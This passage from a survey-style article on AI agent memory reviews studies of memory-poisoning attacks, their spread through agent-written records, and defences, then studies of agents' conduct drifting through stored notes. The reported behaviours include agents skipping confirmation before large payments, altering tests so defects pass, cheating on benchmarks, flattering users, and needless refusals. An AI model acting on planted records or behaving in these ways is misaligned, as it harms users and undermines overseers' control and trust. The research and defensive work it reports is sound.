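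When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the claims meant to influence answers and 91.5% of those meant to trigger actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. These rates also depend on the surrounding program. GPT-5.5 stored fewer claims when it received its documents and memory instructions in the formats used for Claude or Gemini.

The researchers then started new sessions without the original documents, and a separate model chose which records to retrieve. On requests related to the planted record, this model retrieved it 90% to 98% of the time, and the six assistants used it in 42% to 89% of cases once it was in their context. For GPT-5.5, claims about answers were retrieved 92% of the time and used 54% of the time, while claims about actions were retrieved 96% of the time and used 79% of the time. On unrelated requests, retrieval rates across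 the models were 3% to 18%, and use rates were 0% to 17%.

The next table shows the results of the same attacks at all three steps for five of the models. Each retrieval or use rate is calculated only from the attacks that passed the previous step.

| Purpose of the record | Model | Stored | Retrieved | Used | All three | All three, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence answers | GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
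| | GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 0.0% |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| Trigger actions | GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% | 3.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% | 2.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
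| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% | 3.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was protected from the second kind of attack mainly because it rarely stored the record. Its 100% rates are based on only three records, but when the researchers put such records directly into its context, it still acted on 60% of them when the request was related. An agent that takes over a memory store from a model that saves such records more readily would lose most of that protection.

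When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the selecting model with an embedding search, the search returned the planted action records for every request, including unrelated ones. They estimate that this would raise the attack's overall success rate on unrelated requests to as much as 27.5%.

A third study, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), tested 16 attacks on email and calendar assistants. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted records, and the attacks changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. Assistants using the ExpeL memory design were the least affected, with their behaviour changing 28% to 63% of the time depending on the model. The researchers suggest this is because ExpeL stores past attempts as examples, which a model is less likely to treat as established facts.

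### When a planted record spreads

A harmful action can create new records. Suppose an email falsely claims that the user wants a copy of every invoice to go to an outside address, and the agent stores this as a preference. In April it retrieves the preference, sends the copy, and stores a summary of the task, "Sent the April invoice to the client and a copy to the usual address." The store now contains two records that support the attacker's request, both written by the agent.

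*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two records, though one search can return both. Persistence means that the agent retrieves a record from the original write, here the false preference, and propagation means that it retrieves one created or altered in a later session, here the summary.

MemoryDojo consists of 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. The attacker's text appears in one tool result, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stay within one field and have the attack in the first task. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for an attack the researchers refined against that memory system.

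| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Attacker's aim carried out in later tasks | Retrievals that included a propagated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% / 97.9% | 89.8% / 93.4% | 21.0% / 44.0% | 39.7% / 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% / 100.0% | 33.4% / 30.6% | 7.8% / 9.3% | 18.2% / 37.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% / 95.7% | 64.9% / 72.2% | 15.3% / 46.3% | 22.7% / 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% / 77.4% | 56.7% / 71.7% | 7.9% / 21.0% | 21.9% / 46.1% |
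| Memora | 97.9% / 98.9% | 86.2% / 92.8% | 20.4% / 29.8% | 37.7% / 52.3% |

Four systems stored nearly everything, but they differed widely in what happened after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts, which did not include that text. Even when a system retrieved the planted content, the agent followed the unrefined version less than a quarter of the time.

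With the refined attacks, the agents retrieved more propagated records and followed the planted content more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that several agreeing records may look like an established practice. The correlation doesn't prove this, because an agent that follows planted content more often also produces more propagated records. But propagation does make cleanup harder. In A-MEM, deleting only the original record would have left another harmful record in 62.8% of the later retrievals.

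Reusable skills can make a planted step more likely to persist. Dash and colleagues note that Hermes revises its skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as validated. If a skill for sending invoices includes a planted step that sends an extra copy, each successful run seems to confirm that the step belongs there.

### Conditions that weaken an attack

The MemoryDojo results above come from conditions that favour the attacker, since the memory store is almost empty and all the later tasks are in the field that the attack targets. Yang and colleagues also ran sequences that mixed all four fields, and in these the agents carried out the attacker's aim less often. They then repeated the mixed sequences with about 48 earlier conversations (some 500 messages) in memory.

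The legitimate history weakened the attack on all five systems. In Letta, the share of later tasks that retrieved planted content fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never carried out the attacker's aim. With the other four systems, the agent did so in 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks. The likely reason is interference between records, which can hide planted content just as it can hide a user's own library number.

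An attack that rarely succeeds on any one task can still affect many users. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 5.3% of later tasks, but because runs averaged 22 tasks, this happened at least once in 45.2% of runs. If these failures had been spread randomly across tasks, about two thirds of runs would have had at least one, so they must have been concentrated in some runs.

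Existing records protect less reliably when the agent decides what to store. Pulipaka and colleagues compared users with and without earlier memories, using a separate program to write the records. For claims meant to influence answers, earlier memories lowered the share stored from 8.8% to 5.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it from 19.0% to 39.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share hardly changed with the other four models.

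A small store offers little protection when the attacker can guess what the user will ask. Torres and colleagues tested assistants that already held records from a simulated working week. Each attack targeted a likely request, such as emailing a particular colleague, and the attacks still changed the assistants' behaviour about 60% of the time.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies are already trying to plant records in assistants' memory. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found over 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request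 for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its product.

All the cases involved real businesses promoting themselves, not criminals. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that generate these buttons, which explains how it could spread across so many industries.

The report is good evidence of attempts but provides little evidence of their effect. Microsoft does not give figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The financial and medical harms it describes are hypothetical.

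Pulipaka and colleagues found some evidence that consumer products can store planted records. They tried attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted record in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so these counts don't measure how often a new attack would work. The counts also cover only whether the record was stored, which is the first step of an attack.

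Confirmed harm is much harder to find. The Gemini and Amazon Bedrock cases that Dash and colleagues cite as real-world incidents were demonstrations by security researchers. Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket as a sign of the risk. It describes TrapDoor, malware that steals cryptocurrency and spread through 34 software packages, but Yang and colleagues don't trace any loss to a planted record. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a user who gets a biased recommendation has little reason to suspect the assistant's memory.

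### Stopping the write

One defence is to scan incoming text with software built to detect prompt injection. PromptArmor, the best of four detectors tested on MPBench, flagged 67.7% of the attacks and 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.4% of attacks that contained recognizable commands or heavy repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or reports. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. Another detector, CommandSans, caught 52.3% of attacks but also flagged 45% of harmless inputs, which would make it unusable for most people.

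Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, detected 85% of their planted messages that gave orders but 6% of those that made polite requests or false statements. An email saying that Maria has changed her address, for example, contains no order for such a detector to find.

Another approach is to tell the model not to save anything based on a document alone. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several versions of this rule. The table shows how often the models still stored planted claims meant to influence answers. The second number in a cell is for attacks the researchers rebuilt using knowledge of the defence.

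| Model | No defence | Short warning | Detailed rule | Document marked as untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% |
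| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% |

The detailed rule allows a save only when the user has typed a request for one. It worked well against the original attacks on all six models, but the rebuilt attacks got past it more than half the time on Kimi K2.6. Developers therefore have to test a defence against attackers who know about it, using the same model they use in their product.

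Under this rule, users can still save things by asking directly, but the assistant can't learn from documents on its own, such as by noting a new deadline in an email. Much of the usefulness of an email assistant's memory comes from this kind of learning. The rule also relies on everything in the user's message having come from the user. The links that Microsoft found violate this assumption by putting a company's words into the box where the user would type.

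AM-Sentry, a defence designed by Torres and colleagues, tries to keep useful facts while blocking instructions. At its middle setting, a language model scores each proposed record, and ordinary code calculates a risk:

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a plain fact. The origin score is 1.0 for a statement by the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a risk of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. This is above the limit of 0.6, so the system rejects it.

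Maria's supposed new address gets a risk of only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It also passes the system's usefulness test if the model considers it essential, even with the lowest trust score. Separating facts from instructions doesn't help when the attack is a false fact. AM-Sentry's strictest setting also checks whether a record contradicts existing ones and whether it could change what the agent does. A second model looks for signs that the planted text has manipulated the first.

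Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of the assistants' usefulness. Its extra model calls make every write slower and more expensive. A-MAC, which selects records only for usefulness, still let 84% of the attacks into the store on average, so a usefulness filter is a poor substitute for a security check.

### Provenance, confirmation and restoration

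Provenance labels record where the information in a record came from, such as the user, a colleague's email or an unknown website. Dash and colleagues recommend them so that an agent can give less weight to records from untrusted sources or set them aside. The program has to attach the label, since an attacker could falsely attribute planted text to the user. The label also has to stay with the record when the agent rewrites it. If an agent merges the user's words with a sentence from a website, it is safest to give the whole record the website's level of trust, although this downgrades some good information.

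A label showing that a record came from an email can limit how an assistant uses it. The assistant could mention a colleague's new address when asked, yet check with the user before sending a contract there. The label can't show whether the record is true, because a colleague who really has changed address will also announce it by email.

Asking the user to confirm important records would catch some attacks that no filter can recognize. The user may know that Maria hasn't changed her address, or can call her to check. But a vague question in the chat isn't enough, because an attacker's command can be written to take effect when the user gives a routine reply. The most successful attack on OpenClaw's write path worked this way, and the agent stored 67.9% of the records it tried to plant. It would be safer for the program to ask outside the conversation and show the exact record with its source.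 Frequent prompts would interrupt the user, who might soon approve them out of habit.

If a planted record gets through, the operator may be able to restore an earlier version of the store. Suppose the record arrived on 1 May and someone discovers it on 1 June. Restoring the copy from 30 April removes the planted record and anything that propagated from it, but also a month of legitimate records. An operator who has kept the original messages could replay May's writes without the harmful email, but this takes many model calls and requires keeping private messages for longer. With complete provenance, the operator could remove only the planted record and everything derived from it. None of these methods can take back a contract that the assistant has already sent.

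Confirmation and restoration are supported more by reasoning than by experiments. Pulipaka and colleagues list user review, correction, deletion and provenance-based editing as important defences that they did not test systematically.

### Tracing a changed action to a record

An agent may retrieve several records before taking a harmful action, and the most suspicious-looking one may not be the cause. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that retrieves five records before booking a flight. A routine-looking record causes the agent to send the user's payment details to an attacker's address, while an oddly worded one has no effect.

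A direct way to find the cause of a harmful action is to save the agent's state just before the action and continue from there twice, once with the original records and once with the suspected instruction removed from one of them. If the harmful action disappears in the second run, that record probably caused it. Testing four retrieved records this way takes four extra runs for every action, which is too slow for an agent in use.

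DriftGuard runs the replays in advance. The researchers repeated each comparison three times and recorded four outcomes by majority vote: whether the next action changed, whether the attack stopped, whether a rule violation stopped, and whether a failed task now succeeded. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict these outcomes from the task, the history so far and the retrieved records. In use, this model scores every record before the agent acts. If a score exceeds a set limit, a larger model rewrites the record to remove the harmful part and keep the rest.

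The table shows how often planted records from the sleeper attack succeeded on three benchmarks and how much each defence added to the cost of a task.

| Defence | Mem2ActBench | STATE-Bench | DBBench | Added delay | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 23.4% | 35.8% | – | – |
| SMSR | 52.7% | 18.5% | 27.6% | 17.2 s | 1,842 |
| A language model inspects the records | 13.9% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 8.5 s | 3,127 |
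| A-MemGuard | 11.7% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 6.2 s | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 1.5 s | 986 |

DriftGuard also raised the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed under attack on Mem2ActBench, from 11.5% without a defence to 56.1%. It had the lowest attack rates against two other kinds of poisoning too. The cost figures leave out the replays and training, which a developer would have to do beforehand.

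DriftGuard is less good at detecting individual harmful records than these results suggest. On MPBench data, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 41 of every 1,000 retrieved records had a harmful effect. With the limit set so that DriftGuard flagged 10% of the harmless records, it caught 55% of the harmful ones. For every 1,000 records, that would be about 23 correct alarms and 96 false ones. Rewriting a flagged record does less damage than deleting it, but the agents still completed far fewer tasks when the limit was so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every record.

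Propagation could also defeat the method. Suppose the agent retrieves both the false preference about invoices and the summary that mentions "the usual address". Changing only one of them may leave the agent's action the same, because the other still supports it. The replays would then fail to identify either record as a cause. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their training data change only one record at a time and miss such interactions. They also don't guarantee that the method will work against new kinds of attack or in unfamiliar areas of work.

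## Drift in conduct from ordinary use

A developer asks a coding assistant to delete some benchmark results. The assistant asks for confirmation, and the developer tells it to go ahead without checking. It deletes the files and writes a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session it has to apply a company's month-end payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an outside account that nobody has verified. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues ran this payment task with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *The Memory Trap* (2026). The model applied the settings unchecked in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

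Nobody attacked this assistant, and the note grew out of something the developer really said. What changed is the assistant's conduct. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent responds to a fixed set of requests when only its memory store has changed. Let s be 1 if a response has the property of interest, such as acting without asking, and 0 if it doesn't. For N requests, with the model G and the retrieval function R held fixed, the drift by session t is

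D(t) = (1/N) Σ [ s(G(q, R(M(t), q))) − s(G(q, R(M(0), q))) ]

If the agent acts without asking on 5 of 100 requests with its original store and on 30 with its current one, D(t) is 25 percentage points. Because D(t) is an average, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If ten refusals turn into actions and ten actions turn into refusals, D(t) is zero, although the agent now treats 20 requests differently.

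### What counts as drift

The formula doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. An agent that solves more software problems because it stored a useful procedure has changed its responses, but most people would call that an improvement. An agent that switches to metric units because the user asked for them has personalised its answers. Drift becomes a problem when the change goes beyond what the user asked for or what the task requires.

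Drift in conduct differs from forgetting a fact. An assistant that has forgotten a library number gives a wrong answer until someone supplies the number, but it may be as careful and honest as before. Supplying facts does not correct an assistant that has stopped asking before it spends money.

An agent's conduct can also drift within a single run. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refuse a malicious request in words but start inspecting files or changing things a few steps later. The paper calls this "safety drift", but it can happen without a memory store and does not carry over to a new session. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) defines drift more broadly to include departures from what the user currently wants, so an agent that behaves as it always has can still drift if the user's wishes change.

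Some cases are harder to classify. If a user complains that friendly feedback has let errors through and asks for blunt criticism, an assistant that drops its compliments is doing what the user asked. Liang and colleagues had models write notes after ten such conversations and then showed them 40 sound arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 asserted a flaw in about 60% of them, compared with about 1% without the notes. This is drift, because the user wanted the assistant to catch errors, not invent them. A workable test is whether the user's preference changed only the wording of a review or also its verdict, since a preference for bluntness has no bearing on whether an argument is sound.

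An agent that has stored only its successes is another hard case. Its records may all be true, and it may complete more tasks than before, but if it also begins to carry out requests it used to refuse, it has both improved and drifted.

### Harmless tasks and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested that case with seven models. Their agents collected records only from harmless tasks and were then given separate harmful ones. In one version the agents used Agent Workflow Memory, whose store was fixed after 812 web tasks or 269 household tasks, and in the other they used ReasoningBank and kept adding records as they worked.

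The harmful tasks came from three benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 tasks for agents that control a web browser, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657, and SafeAgentBench has 269 dangerous instructions for a simulated household robot. GPT-4o judged the results. The table shows the share of unsafe outcomes before and after the agents received the fixed store.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
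|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

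The share rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the increases are small. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's six-point rise on BrowserART represents six tasks. But chance alone would rarely move every model in the same direction on every benchmark.

When the agents kept adding records, the share rose early and stayed up. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's share on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level. In the household tests with Qwen3-14B, agents that retrieved seven or nine records at a time also behaved less safely than agents that retrieved one or three.

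Long prompts can harm a model's performance whatever they contain. To control for length, Zhao and colleagues removed the records and had GPT-4o pad the system instructions to the same average length.

| Model | BrowserART: before | With records | With padding | SafeAgentBench: before | With records | With padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
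| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

With padding, every model stayed within about three points of its starting level. Something in the records themselves caused the change.

The proposed explanation is that an agent learns from records of completed tasks how to proceed, but not when to hold back. In one household example, the agent is told to open a cabinet and break a window. One of the records it retrieves contains the advice that following a sequence of steps can complete a task. The agent judges this advice applicable and lists the steps, ending with breaking the window. This resembles the experience following described earlier, except that the agent copies a readiness to act instead of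 a particular solution.

Three annotators examined the cases in which adding records had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 50% of these cases to general procedures like the one above, 45% to actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and 5% to records that only corrected the format of the agent's output. On SafeAgentBench, however, format corrections accounted for 26.5% of GPT-4o's cases and 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In those cases a formatting failure had previously blocked the dangerous task, so this part of the measured drift came from the agent becoming more competent rather than less cautious.

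These results are also in tension with the same group's earlier finding that agents barely react when someone corrupts their short stored lessons, since ReasoningBank's records are short lessons and they affected behaviour here. Perhaps a list of completed tasks encourages action even when the model makes little use of the advice in it. Repeating the safety tests with scrambled lessons would help settle this.

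### The cost of storing refusals

A deployed agent will also receive harmful requests, and its later conduct depends on what it stores about them. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks with the harmless ones and controlled what entered the store. The agents became steadily less safe when the store received only completed harmful tasks. When it received refusals, alone or with completed tasks, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also fewer harmless ones, which suggests that they had begun to refuse needlessly.

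Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Stored refusals cut the share of these that the agent carries out from 50% to 30%, but they also make it refuse 3% of the harmless requests. The agent then carries out two fewer harmful requests and refuses about 30 harmless ones. A bank might accept that, but the makers of a recipe assistant probably wouldn't.

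Filters meant to keep wrong records out of a store can make the imbalance worse. A filter that accepts only completed tasks discards every refusal, including correct ones, so the store contains only examples of the agent going ahead.

### Learning what earns good ratings

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss of refusals in a coding agent. Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through real software problems from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and stored the strategies it drew from them. In a separate test of requests for harmful code, adding these strategies to its prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its responses with the strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

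In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. They gave seven models a new request for which the best-rated action was wrong. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a medical assistant, offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often. Without the histories, no model did so.

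Since the researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, these results show that agents can adopt a false pattern, but not how often such patterns arise. A longer simulation allowed a false pattern to develop on its own. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated users, and the researchers tested it on the same ten requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Ten requests give only a coarse measurement, but the highly rated refund is a plausible cause, which suggests that a single incident can be enough to change an agent's conduct.

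As a simple remedy, Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the tests with past ratings, the average share of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Permissions that outgrow the occasion

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues tested the same idea on newer models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though they used different tasks, so their work isn't an exact replication.

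The agents first did low-stakes chores, such as deleting a to-do file. Whenever an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to bother asking. The agent then wrote a note for itself. In a fresh session, it was given a new task with a hidden problem that it could find by looking. It also received either the note, the full transcript of the chore or no memory. A model rated the stakes from 1 to 10, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9. The table shows how often each model went ahead without asking in 100 scenarios from everyday life, such as cancelling a patient's care visit.

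| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Although all the chores involved coding, the notes affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks. The notes also led the models to skip checks that would not have disturbed anybody, even though the developer had only asked the agent to stop interrupting. In tasks where an optional tool would have revealed the problem and no user was available to ask, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not use the tool in most runs that included a note.

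Liang and colleagues explain this in terms of scope, meaning the situations a memory covers. A note is too broad if it covers situations in which the original conversation doesn't justify the habit. For example, when "don't ask before deleting scratch files" becomes "don't ask", the note also covers the payment run. An agent can also apply a memory beyond its stated scope. A transcript has the same scope as the conversation it records, so the effect of transcripts must come from how the agent reads them.

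Checking an agent's memory for overbroad notes would miss much of the risk. A model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instructions behind them, but in one comparison the narrower notes still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its rate of unsafe actions also rose.

The same thing can happen with a method of working. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions on code that was correct and locked, with outdated tests, so updating the test was the right repair. They then met 50 cases in which the locked code contained a broken safeguard and the test was right to fail. In 82% of runs with notes from the earlier sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 3% of runs without memory. The rate rose from 36% to 96% for GPT-5.6 and from 5%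 to 41% for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5 it rose only from zero to 5%, although a safety classifier ended 39% of its sessions early. These rates are based on six sets of notes per model. After 15 sessions instead of ten, Opus 4.8's rate was only 18%, so the results may depend heavily on how a few notes happened to turn out.

Newer models aren't always safer. ImpossibleBench is a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's cheating rate on it by 4 points and Opus 4.8's by 45, from 29% to 74%. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%, but this count treats runs that reached the message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%.

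A conversation can have this effect without an explicit waiver. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) traces 24 rounds of routine chat between a user and an OpenClaw agent running on MiniMax M2.7. Over the conversation the agent settled into logging things on its own, keeping its answers short and proposing next steps, and it wrote these habits into its long-term memory file as defaults. No single message caused the harm. Models can also produce such instructions without a user's influence. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that some of its models had, during training, written unauthorised instructions into summaries meant for their own later use.

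### Judgement and tone

Drift also affects how an assistant judges its user's work. Liang and colleagues wrote messages in which a user describes a painful event, asks for kindness and mentions a hobby where criticism hurts. Models that had stored notes from these conversations later reviewed unrelated work. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the error in 21.8% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 15.6%. When Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to choose the better of two poems and the weaker one was presented as the user's, it picked the user's poem 84% of the time, up from 52.5%. The shift was statistically clear in 14 of 20 comparisons and largest for the poems, where a model has the least to check its judgement against.

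This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Liang and colleagues cite several other benchmarks from 2026 in which stored information about users increased sycophancy or leaked into unrelated tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a related danger, in which true stored personal facts make a harmful request look legitimate.

Sycophancy can also come from the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please and led it to validate doubts and fuel anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. A user with a long history of saved memories could easily have blamed those memories for the change, and nothing in the conversation would have shown that the update was the cause.

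In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler changes in how models justify their advice. They collected 422 questions that have no single right answer and don't depend on who is asking, such as how to handle a dispute at work. Before each question they added a personal detail, as a memory system might, such as the user's age, occupation or disability. A language model then assigned each step of the answer's reasoning to one of 11 value categories, such as preventing harm or getting a task done.

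To compare the reasoning with and without the detail, the researchers lined up the two sequences of categories in the way that produced the fewest mismatches. One of their two scores is

drift = mismatches / length of the longer sequence

If an answer moves from protection to practicality to fairness, and the personal detail replaces the practical step with one about feelings, the score is 1/3. Meaningless additions such as filler words also change the reasoning a little, so Fang and colleagues report how far the average rises above that noise:

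d = (average with the detail − average with noise) / standard deviation with noise

On their other score, which also compares how often each category occurs, d ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B, from 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Mentioning that the user was transgender or disabled generally had the largest effects.

The answers often remained plausible, which makes the change hard for users to notice. It is unclear how much harm it does. Fang and colleagues describe the shifts as signals of risk, not direct evidence of harm, although people rated the affected answers as less helpful. The experiment did not test retrieval, because the detail was placed directly before the question. A memory store that did not return the user's disability for a question about an office dispute would avoid the problem. Further training reduced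 the drift but had mixed effects on the models' other abilities.

### How strong the evidence is

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, and researchers often chose tasks where they expected problems. Liang and colleagues deliberately placed every later task outside the memory's scope. Their percentages can show that a memory store causes drift, but they don't measure the share of users who will experience it.

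Ordinary use doesn't always make an agent less safe. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), a study of poisoned records, included a control in which agents accumulated only clean ones. After five sessions, their average safety score was about 14% higher than at the start. Stored refusals also made agents more cautious in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so the direction of drift probably depends on what the harmless records contain.

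Automatic judges cast doubt on only some of these results. A judge can misread a response, and GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the tested models in the study by Zhao and colleagues. But Liang and colleagues detected altered tests by running them against the broken code, which requires no judgement, and their results include some of the largest effects. The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Claude Fable 5 resisted the permission notes far better than its predecessors, so figures from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be a poor guide to current agents. But Opus 4.8's cheating is a reason not to assume that the problem will disappear with the next model.

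The largest gap in the evidence is long-term observation of deployed agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists some public incidents, but they fit the definition poorly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay became abusive within 16 hours of release because people sent it abusive messages. ChatGPT addressed users by first names they had never given it, including users who had turned memory off.

### Replaying fixed requests

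An operator can't measure drift just by counting an agent's mistakes over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one agent with memory and one without it process, in order, 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated for both agents because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

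The researchers keep the test requests fixed and change only the memory store. They build the store from the first 200 interactions, save a copy, and run 40 test requests against that copy without writing anything back. They repeat this after 400 interactions, 600, and so on. They also send each request to the same model with no memory. They attribute a violation to memory only if the response with memory is unsafe, the response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to a retrieved record.

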